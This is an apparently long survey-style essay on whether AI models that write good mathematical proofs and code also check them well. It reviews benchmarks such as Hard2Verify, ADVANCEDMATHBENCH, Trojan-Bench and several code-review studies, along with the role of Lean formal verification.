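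Real solutions fail this way. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts mark every step of three models' answers to recent Olympiad problems. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

A right final answer is weak evidence that the argument behind it is valid. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experienced Olympiad contestants check the arguments in solutions that reached the known answers to competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had reached the right answer about equally often, but also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Of more than 1,700 incorrect proofs, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem.

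### A flawed proof of a true theorem

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, give an example in which the theorem is true and almost every step is right. The problem concerns smooth closed curves that do not cross themselves and that all enclose the same area A. The task is to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter. In outline, a model's proof runs as follows:

1. Write the perimeter L as an integral along the curve, with the enclosed area as a constraint.
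2. Use Lagrange multipliers to find the stationary curves, meaning those whose perimeter does not change, to first order, under small changes that preserve the area.
3. Show that a stationary curve has constant curvature and is therefore a circle.
4. Conclude that the circle is the shortest curve, so that L² ≥ 4πA for every curve.

The last step does not follow. If a shortest curve exists, it must be stationary and therefore a circle, but the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists.

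A checker can expose the gap by replacing "shortest" with "longest" throughout. A longest curve would also have to be stationary, so the first three steps stay the same, and the fourth concludes that the circle has the longest perimeter. That is false, because a long, thin loop can enclose the same area with an arbitrarily large perimeter. Since the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion, it cannot prove the original claim.

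The proof also contains a smaller slip. It defines a direction pointing to the right of the curve, then applies a curvature formula that assumes a direction pointing to the left. This gives the curvature the wrong sign, but the curvature is still constant, so the curve is a circle. A good checker notices the slip, sees that it doesn't affect the conclusion, and keeps reading. The proof does fail, but a checker that rejects it because of the sign has misidentified the reason.

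Comparing conclusions, as in the latent-solver model, would not help here, because a checker that can recall the theorem would reach the same conclusion as the proof. To catch the error, the checker has to examine what each step assumes.

### Scores for writing and checking

ADVANCEDMATHBENCH tests the same 11 models on both skills. It tests writing with 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, and checking with 888 model-written proofs. Experts with doctoral-level training annotated these proofs, separating fatal errors, which destroy the argument, from recoverable ones such as the sign slip above. A proof counts as correct only if it has neither, so a checker that accepts a proof with one recoverable error has made a mistake.

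Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so the set contains many plausible errors. Detection rates might well be higher on ordinary proofs. The checkers had no reference solution.

The benchmark also scores the reasons for a verdict. A correct rejection earns full credit if the checker found all the relevant errors, three quarters if it found the main one but was otherwise imperfect, and half if its reasons were mostly wrong. The overall checking score is the harmonic mean of this credited detection rate and the equivalent score on valid proofs. It resembles balanced accuracy but penalises a large gap between the two scores more. The table gives the plain detection rate, which ignores reasons.

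| Model | Undergraduate proofs written | Doctoral-level proofs written | Valid proofs accepted | Detection rate | Checking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 64.5 | 48.9 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 53.3 | 46.1 | 78.4 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0 | 33.5 | 91.5 | 55.2 | 58.5 |
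| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 28.9 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 26.7 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 57.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 17.8 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 55.2 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0 | 16.7 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 46.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 47.9 |

The models rank similarly at writing and checking proofs. In this table, the checking score has a Spearman rank correlation of 0.60 with the writing score for undergraduate problems and 0.75 with the writing score for doctoral-level ones. A correlation of 1 means two orderings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude Opus 4.8, which ranks second and joint third on the two writing scores but ninth at checking. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.82 and 0.89.

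Opus scores badly at checking because it is lenient. It accepted 96% of the valid proofs but flagged only 38% of the flawed ones. But when it flagged a flawed proof, its reasons earned about 92% of the available credit, the highest share of any model, against about 75% for GPT-5.5 (xhigh). Opus may have flagged only the clearest errors, which are also the easiest to explain. We can't tell from the scores whether it missed the other errors or noticed them and considered them minor.

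Kong and colleagues emphasise a much weaker rank correlation, 0.21, between writing and the overall checking score. It comes from the 31 doctoral-level problems that appear in both halves of the benchmark, with 91 proofs to check. On these problems, writing correlated at 0.78 with the credited detection rate and at −0.49 with the score on valid proofs, so better proof writers tended to catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. GPT-5.5 (xhigh) accepted only 53% of the valid proofs in this subset.

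With 11 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.21 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.7, so this result does not contradict the 0.60 found on the larger set. The high correlation with detection is more useful for judging transfer, because the false alarms seem to come from applying a different standard from the experts, which a model can do even when it follows the mathematics perfectly. In the full set, GPT-5.5 (xhigh) rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It objected to steps that mathematicians conventionally omit, to equivalent formulations and to choices of notation. The checkers were prompted to judge under-justified steps conservatively, but the prompt did not specify how much detail was enough.

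### What the two halves of the benchmark can and cannot settle

Kong and colleagues also compared the errors GPT-5.5 (xhigh) makes when writing proofs with the errors it misses when checking them. Faulty inferences and incomplete arguments accounted for 30% of its own failed proofs but 88% of the flawed proofs it wrongly accepted. They conclude that a model that can avoid an error when writing cannot necessarily detect it in someone else's proof.

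These percentages are poor evidence for that claim, though it may be true. If most of the flawed proofs in the set contained faulty inferences, most of the missed errors would be faulty inferences too, even if the checker caught the majority of faulty inferences. Misreading the problem, the most common failure when GPT-5.5 wrote proofs, may also be easier to spot. A fair comparison would need the detection rate for each type of error.

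The writing scores come from an automatic checker. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on expert annotations, gave it reference solutions, and accepted a proof only if the model approved it in all eight separate readings. On 94 proofs not used in training, this system accepted 79% of the valid ones and flagged 85% of the flawed ones. With those error rates, a model that writes valid proofs 70% of the time would score about 60%, and one that does so 30% of the time would score about 34%, so a true gap of 40 points would be measured as about 26.

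If such errors affect all models equally, they compress the scores but preserve the ranking. However, Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch, so the best writers' scores may be somewhat too high. Other benchmarks also rely on automatic checkers. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) has 300 proof tasks drawn from research in theoretical computer science, and its checker matched expert judgments more than 90% of the time. GPT-5.6-Pro solved 68% of the tasks, as graded by this checker.

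### Judging one's own steps

Hard2Verify tests scrutiny of individual steps in a solution. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, and experts labelled all 1,860 steps. A step counted as wrong if it was false, rested on an earlier mistake or used a result without proper justification. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right.

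Each of the three generators then checked its own solutions. On all but a few problems, it judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a checker may not need to be as capable as the best generators.

This comparison sets a low bar, however. Suppose a share s of the steps is right, and the checker has a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f. Then

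share judged correctly − share written correctly = (1 − s)d − sf.

A checker that approves every step has d = f = 0, so the difference between its checking and writing accuracy is zero. Its checking accuracy is higher if it flags more wrong steps than right ones. With s = 0.6, d = 0.2 and f = 0.05, a model writes 60% of the steps correctly and judges 65% correctly, but misses 80% of the errors.

For a model, checking its own steps also differs from checking another model's. If a misconception about the mathematics led it to write a false step, the same misconception will probably lead it to accept the step on rereading. If the step is correct, the method is familiar and the model is unlikely to reject it. Another model's proof may use an unfamiliar method, which makes the checker more likely to reject correct steps, but the checker may not share the misconceptions behind that proof's mistakes.

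Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fit this account. It accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's, and it detected errors least often in its own work. But GPT-5 also detected errors least often in Gemini's work, so at least some of Gemini's errors were hard to see. In the Open Proof Corpus, three of the four models tested this way also judged their own proofs less accurately than any other model's. The worst was o3, which judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly. These results show that self-checking is less reliable, but they do not separate shared mistakes from errors that any checker would have missed.

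Pandit and colleagues also compared 29 checkers on all the steps. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, and Llama 3.3 70B only 54.3%. The weaker general-purpose models generally failed by approving nearly every step. Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-ranking checker from ByteDance, approved a step in which Gemini had shown that an equation held at a single point and then assumed it held everywhere.

The checkers' ranking roughly followed their ability to solve hard mathematics problems, though Pandit and colleagues did not measure the correlation. They suggest that checking may require a certain level of solving skill. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which is specialised for scoring steps, reached only 55.8%.

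### Agreement with expert graders

The best models can look as reliable as people when they only have to judge a proof valid or invalid. Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5's verdict matched the human label on 89.3% of 292 proofs. Two people judging the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time.

Grading on a scale with partial credit is more demanding. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built Trojan-Bench, a dataset of 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They started with correct solutions, chose a target grade between 0 and 7 for each, and planted errors that would bring the solution down to that grade under the marking scheme. Two experts then graded the solutions.

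The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The two experts' grades had a weighted kappa of 0.76. They matched exactly 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the expert grades as closely as the experts agreed with each other (0.76). The models stayed below 0.70 even when given a reference solution and the marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 with neither. With only 48 solutions, the gap between 0.70 and 0.76 could be partly chance, but the gap between 0.53 and 0.76 is harder to attribute to chance.

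The planted errors help explain why these results look worse than GPT-5's. A solution with a few altered lines still has the structure of a correct proof, while many naturally occurring failures have more obvious flaws. Partial credit also requires the checker to decide how much of the argument still holds despite an error. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded Olympiad solutions in *REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025), it separated complete solutions from incomplete ones well, but almost never gave fewer than 3 points out of 7, even to solutions that had made no progress.

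*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison at university level. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems in ten fields, and both 48 experts and seven models graded them. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table compares three of the model graders with the experts. Its false alarm rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from the published pass rates.

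| Grader | Proofs passed | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 62.0% | about 9% | about 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 60.4% | 12.3% | about 74% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 25.2% | about 2% | about 61% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', partly because its mistakes cancelled out. It passed about 40% of the flawed proofs and failed 12% of the sound ones. Comparing only overall pass rates would miss both problems.

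The graders' errors also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored them about 0.15 lower than the experts, apparently because they penalised proofs for omitting routine steps that the experts didn't require.

Combinatorics was also a weak field for proof writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote passing proofs for only 27.3% of its problems, compared with 100% in differential equations. A grader can inflate scores only on poor proofs, and combinatorics had many of them, so the inflated scores there do not show that models grade more leniently when they cannot solve the problems.

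The two studies give mixed evidence that skill at writing proofs carries over to grading them. Gemini 3 Pro was the best proof writer in QEDBENCH, with an 86.4% pass rate. On Trojan-Bench, its agreement with the experts was only 0.45, even with the reference and marking scheme, and it graded solutions about 1.4 points too high on average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached an agreement of 0.64 under the same conditions.

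### What a reference solution adds

Krumdick and colleagues found that an expert's solution greatly improved GPT-4o's judgment on questions it had failed. For proofs, the benefit depends on what the checker has to decide. Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight checkers the official solution and asked whether each proof was valid. The checkers' accuracy changed by −2.7 to +4.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

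The difference makes sense, because a proof can be valid without following the reference, or reach the same conclusion through invalid reasoning. For example, a reference proof of the circle theorem that used Fourier series would confirm the theorem, but it would not show that the other argument had failed to prove that a shortest curve exists.

References help more with partial credit, especially when they come with instructions for awarding points. Mahdavi and colleagues tested this on two sets of Olympiad solutions, using quadratic weighted kappa:

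| What Gemini 2.5 Pro received | MathArena solutions | IMO Shortlist solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution only | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Also a similar reference solution | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Also a marking scheme derived from the reference | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| The same, with a more carefully designed scheme | 0.72–0.73 | 0.71–0.72 |

On both sets, the marking scheme added more than the reference did. The model wrote the scheme itself by breaking the reference into steps and dividing seven points among them, so the scheme contained no information beyond the reference. It probably helps because it fixes what each part of the argument is worth before the model sees how much of the argument the solution completed.

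On Trojan-Bench, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed more closely with the experts when they were not given the reference and marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues report that these smaller models often failed to follow the reference and made things up instead.

Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that more detailed grading instructions have limited value, because changing the instructions had little effect on their best grader, GPT-5.2 Pro. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under a general standard of correctness and at 0.67 under stricter instructions, which penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. However, the experts had graded by the general standard, so there was no reason to expect the stricter instructions to bring the model's scores closer to theirs. The result still suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro barely changed its grading when told to apply a different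 standard.

### What a proof assistant settles

A proof assistant checks the individual steps of a proof in place of a human reader. In Lean, a widely used one, the author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every inference follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. Persuasive writing does not affect the result. A formal version of the circle proof would fail at the last step, because the kernel would reject the use of a shortest curve without a proof that one exists.

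Until recently, few models could write such proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues report that Goedel-Prover-V2, a 2025 model trained to write formal proofs, solved less than 19% of a set of university competition problems, and that the private system Seed-Prover solved 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary mathematical prose, solved almost 83% of a sample of the same problems. By November 2026, AI systems were producing formal proofs of major open problems.

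The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. *FormalProofBench* (2026), for example, pairs each problem in ordinary language with a corresponding statement in Lean. The kernel checks the model's proof against the Lean statement, but someone has to judge whether the two versions of the problem match.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows how much can depend on that judgment. In November 2026, PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the conjecture. The paper also supplied a complete formalisation in Lean. The theorem implies that quantum computers are at most polynomially faster than classical ones on random inputs, measured by how much of the input they must read. Human scrutiny alone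 had not been fully reliable on this problem. Scott Aaronson, who posed it with Andris Ambainis, recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he blogged in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

The conjecture concerns polynomials in n variables, where each variable is 0 or 1 and the polynomial's value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable measures how much the polynomial's value changes, on average, when that variable flips. The conjecture is that if the polynomial has degree d and its variance is at least some constant v, then at least one variable has an influence of at least 1/poly(d), meaning 1 divided by some polynomial in d. This is hard to prove because the bound does not depend on n.

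A formal version could lose this feature through a change in word order:

- **Intended:** there is one polynomial q such that, for every n and d, every polynomial of this kind has a variable with an influence of at least 1/q(d).
- **Mistaken:** for every n, there is a polynomial q such that, for every d, every polynomial of this kind has a variable with an influence of at least 1/q(d).

The mistaken version is easy to prove. The influences of all n variables add up to at least the variance v, so the largest is at least v/n. Because the mistaken version fixes n before choosing q, q can be the constant n/v. The kernel would accept this proof, which is correct but doesn't prove the intended statement.

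To rule out such mistakes, a reader has to examine the formal statement and every definition it uses, including those of degree, variance and influence. This takes mathematical judgment, but usually far less reading than the proof does. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), Jim Halverson also checked the PSI proof, and the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined its formal version in Lean.

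Formal verification saves more work the longer the proof is. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson reports that the formal proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic models, has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. No one could check that many lines by hand, but a mathematician can read the final statement and trace the definitions it depends on.

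A certificate does not make the proof understandable, though. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, some with Lean certificates, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

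## Writing code and reviewing it

Most software has no formal statement of the kind Lean needs. Programmers usually work from a description in ordinary language, such as a bug report, and their tests check the program against it on a few chosen inputs. The programmer can pick an approach they understand, then test and revise the code until it works. A reviewer has to infer what the change is for, follow code they would have written differently, and decide which faults deserve a comment, often without running the code.

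In some benchmarks, the checker only judges whether the code meets its requirement. In others, it writes review comments, which is closer to everyday code review but harder to score.

### A bug that passes the visible tests

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's isnull search option finds records where a field is empty (True) or filled (False). Someone asked in a bug report whether Django should reject any other value. A coding agent added a condition that raises an error when the value is "not in (True, False)", and wrote a test for the new behaviour.

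The condition looks right, but Python treats 1 as equal to True and 0 as equal to False, so both numbers get through:

| Value | Boolean? | Result of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Accepted, correctly |
| False | Yes | Accepted, correctly |
| "yes" | No | Rejected, correctly |
| 1 | No | Accepted, wrongly |
| 0 | No | Accepted, wrongly |

A test that tries only the first three values passes, but the project's official test, which the agent could not see, fails. The fix is to check the value's type instead of comparing it with True and False.

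A model that writes Python well almost certainly knows that 1 equals True, but to find this bug it also has to think of trying 1, and nothing in the patch suggests it. Bugs of this kind are common and hard to see. In the main set that Guo and colleagues collected, GPT-5.4 left out some required behaviour in 76 of 154 submissions. In a smaller subset, Llama-3.1-8B saw only the patches and accepted all nine that had such omissions, while GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defective patches.

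### Rejecting correct code

Checkers also reject code that works. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) call this overcorrection. They asked five models to judge, without running the code, whether programs met their written requirements. The programs came from over 700 short Python tasks in three benchmarks, with one correct program and one buggy program per task. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix whenever the answer was no. The table gives the false alarm rates on HumanEval, one of the three benchmarks.

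| Checker | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

Every model rejected correct programs more often when asked for a fix than when asked for a verdict alone. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the share of correct programs rejected rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, while the share of buggy programs accepted fell only from 11.5% to 7.9%. Balanced accuracy therefore dropped from about 73% to about 66%.

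Jin and Chen also sorted the models' reasons for rejecting correct programs. Of these, 48% claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task, 13% claimed a boundary error, and 12% misread the requirement.

Some of these rejections were right, however. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and audited the labels. In the MBPP benchmark, the released tests defined their checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. Some of the supposedly correct programs were also wrong. In one task, the program must find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the reference program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The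 benchmark would have counted a correct rejection of this program as a false alarm.

Farrag first tested the programs more thoroughly and removed those whose labels did not hold up. He then looked for counterexamples to the remaining "correct" programs and found 79 that fail on valid inputs. These corrections changed the false alarm rates considerably:

| Models and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
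|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, after stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, after the search for counterexamples | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last two rows also include Java programs. In the last row, the checkers accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs with either prompt.

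The final row probably makes the checkers look slightly too good. Farrag searched mostly programs that the checkers had rejected, and so would usually have missed a hidden defect in a program that every checker accepted. The row also leaves out 29 programs that fail only at a numeric limit, such as the largest integer a language can store. If those programs count as correct, the rates rise to 5.0% and 8.7%.

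Bad labels can explain only part of the difference between the two studies, since the newer models raised about a third as many false alarms even under the original scoring. They may be better checkers, although the system prompts and sampling settings also changed. Farrag's comparison of models from the same developer also suggests that more capable models raise fewer false alarms. With the prompt that asked for a fix and the labels from the stronger tests, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, against 18.4% for the smaller Qwen 3.8 Flash.

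Even a low false alarm rate matters when most code is sound. If 10% of submissions were buggy, the final row's rates for the prompt that asks for a fix would mean that about 35% of rejected submissions were correct. Those rates also come from short, self-contained functions. Farrag cites a benchmark of hardware designs on which twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

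### What counts as a correct comment

Scoring comments is harder than scoring verdicts because two good reviewers may raise different points about the same change. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 104 papers from 2015 to 2025. Some compare the wording of a comment with a human's. Others check whether a review covers the problems on a prepared list, or count how many comments developers accept or act on. Khan and colleagues conclude that many of the metrics are uncalibrated or poorly matched to the task, and that few benchmarks run the code.

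Comparing a review's wording with a human's is the least suitable method for measuring transfer. *TREAT* (2025), a set of tests for code models, includes a score for how closely a model's review resembles a human's. The best models reached only 35% similarity on JavaScript. GPT-5 did well on most of the coding tasks and often wrote detailed, high-quality reviews, but it could earn little credit when the human reviewer had missed the main problem. A benchmark scored this way could show a weak link between coding and reviewing even if the best coders were also the best reviewers.

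Judging reviews by people's preferences can give very different results. For *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (2025), Heumüller and Ortmeier collected 280 requests from a website where programmers ask for reviews of their code. Human judges ranked ChatGPT's comments above the best human responses, including answers the requesters had accepted. This kind of ranking allows for several good answers, but a clear and confident comment can rank highly without being correct.

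### A smaller model ahead of a larger one

Comparing a review with a list of known problems gives two measures. Precision is the share of the review's comments that match a listed problem, and recall is the share of listed problems that the comments cover. Their harmonic mean, F1, is high only when both are high.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) compared five models' F1 scores on 150 code changes. They made 100 of the changes by planting a known bug, such as an off-by-one error or a missing input check, in realistic code. The other 50 were real bug fixes from eight open-source projects.

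| Checker | Price rank (1 = dearest) | F1, all changes | F1, synthetic | F1, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0.365 | 0.847 | 0.066 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0.343 | 0.796 | 0.050 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 | 0.326 | 0.753 | 0.038 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5 | 0.322 | 0.804 | 0.007 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 4 | 0.310 | 0.774 | 0.008 |

Haiku beat the larger Sonnet slightly on both kinds of change. It found more of the listed problems (92 against 80) because it commented more often, but its precision was lower (0.486 against 0.558). When the team gave serious problems more weight, Sonnet came out ahead, with an F1 of 0.543 against Haiku's 0.485. Which model reviews better therefore depends partly on how serious a problem must be to deserve a comment. F1 combines a reviewer's threshold for commenting with its ability to tell good code from bad.

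The drop from 0.847 to 0.066 is harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues labeled the real changes automatically, treating the lines that each fix removed or changed as the location of the bug, although a fix often includes tidying unrelated to the bug. They also don't describe reversing the fixes to restore the faulty versions. If the models saw the fixes as merged, the supposed bugs were in lines that the change was deleting, and a good reviewer would have had little to report.

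The team's second test gives a better idea of what these models can do. It used 50 other real changes, in which people had listed 136 problems. Sonnet's F1 was 0.271. Haiku's was 0.364, which is still far below 0.847 but more than five times its score on the automatically labelled changes. This difference suggests that those labels, or the changes themselves, account for much of the drop.

Incomplete human labels explain only part of this remaining gap. They lower measured precision because a valid comment counts as wrong if nobody listed the problem. Some of Haiku's 116 unmatched comments may have been valid. But incomplete labels cannot explain why Haiku missed 80 of the 136 problems that people had listed.

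Kumar and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the size of the changes. F1 was 0.657 for changes of under 10 lines and 0.043 for those of over 150. However, all 100 synthetic changes had at most 40 lines, while only 2 of the 50 real changes had fewer than about 50. The data therefore don't show how much of the fall is due to size and how much is due to using real changes, which were labelled differently.

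The study did not measure how well the five models write code, so it does not directly test whether that skill carries over to reviewing. Price is a rough substitute for general ability, and its rank correlation with F1 is only 0.1 on the synthetic changes but 0.9 on the real ones, despite the paper's title. With five models, neither correlation is statistically significant, since unrelated rankings would produce one at least as strong as 0.9, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The results show that a cheaper model can beat a more expensive one from the same developer, but they cannot show how coding and reviewing are related in general.

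### The same models as writers and reviewers

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured both skills in Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote programs for 116 medium and hard competition problems. It then reviewed its own programs and the other model's without running them, and returned either the original program or a corrected one. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether each program was right.

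| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Failures fixed | Working programs broken | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |

Claude wrote better programs than GPT-5.5 and was also the better reviewer of both sets. When they reviewed Claude's programs, the main difference was that GPT-5.5 broke 13 working programs and Claude broke three. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a sound method with one that failed.

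This apparent transfer may not have required Claude to scrutinize anything, because the reviewer had to return a complete program and could ignore the draft and solve the problem again. If Claude had done that with every GPT-5.5 draft, about 106 programs should have passed, as when it worked alone, and 104 did. GPT-5.5 seems to have benefited from the drafts. It had solved 83 problems alone, but after its review, 98 of its own programs and 96 of Claude's passed. Some of the improvements, though, had little to do with finding bugs. In one case, Claude fixed a GPT-5.5 submission by removing formatting marks that had prevented the grader from reading it.

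A stricter design would require each model to give a verdict before rewriting any code. It would also need many more than two models, since even five were too few to establish a correlation.

### What running the code adds

A checker that only reads a program has to predict what it will do. Running the program lets the checker observe this instead. If a test is right and the program fails it, the program is wrong, however convincing the code looks. If the program passes, the checker still has to decide which other inputs matter and what the right output would be for each.

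Guo and colleagues tested how much this helps. They gave the results of the official tests to six models, all smaller or older than the GPT-5.4 agent whose patches those models were checking. Two of the six then classified all 122 patches correctly, but the official tests had also determined the labels, so the models only had to repeat the results.

Most new code has no official tests, so the team also tried tests written by another model. They kept a test only if it failed on the code before the patch, since a test that already passes cannot show that the patch added anything. A procedure that combined these tests with automatic error checks and a model's verdict flagged 76% of the defective GPT-5.4 patches, but also 66% of the acceptable ones. Most of the false alarms came from cases that the automatic checks left to the model.

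Guo and colleagues also found no consistent relation between a checker's size and its performance. Given an organised summary of each patch but no test results, Llama-3.1-8B caught 70% of the defects, while Qwen3-235B, with nearly thirty times as many parameters, caught 28%. Llama may have caught more partly because it was more likely to reject any patch. Detection rates alone do not measure how well a checker separates good patches from bad ones.

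Tests help less when they cover only the obvious cases. When Farrag showed checkers the results of running the examples printed in each requirement, the checkers' false alarm rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points. The rate did not clearly change when he used the labels from his search for counterexamples.

Being able to run code also helps only if the checker runs the right code. Farrag let a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra run Python while it reviewed 300 programs, and it used commands in 171 of the reviews. In 168 of these, it ran only its own version of the program, which tested its proposed fix but not its claim that the original was broken. The agent caught every buggy program but also rejected 18.2% of those labelled correct.

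Jin and Chen got more information from the checker's proposed fix by running both it and the original program. Their filter overturns a rejection if the fix fails where the original passed. It also overturns a rejection if both programs pass the tests and give the same outputs on a set of generated inputs, since the fix was then unnecessary. On HumanEval, this cut the average false alarm rate from 54.8% to 16.3%. The filter used the benchmark's own tests, which a reviewer would not normally have, but Farrag found that it worked about as well with only the examples in the requirement. Most of the overturned rejections in his study came from comparing the two programs' outputs.

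### When the tests already pass

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, studied bugs that ordinary tests miss. They collected 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, all of which passed a popular benchmark's tests. Stronger tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 of the patches were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch and could write and run their own tests. The table gives the models' results at the highest of three effort settings.

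| Checker | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 | 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 55 | 3 of 35 | 71.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28 of 55 | 4 of 35 | 68.8% |

The order matches the models' general strength, but the differences are too small to establish a ranking. All three missed nearly half or more of the wrong patches, a much worse result than on Farrag's short functions with planted bugs.

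Across all effort settings, 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch had described the relevant defect. Accepting those patches may have been reasonable. A model that later classified the 55 wrong patches judged that the bug report clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of them, and did not require it for 32. At high effort, Opus accepted just one of the 6 for which the behaviour was clearly required. The apparent failures of detection may therefore be partly disagreements about what the programmer had asked for.

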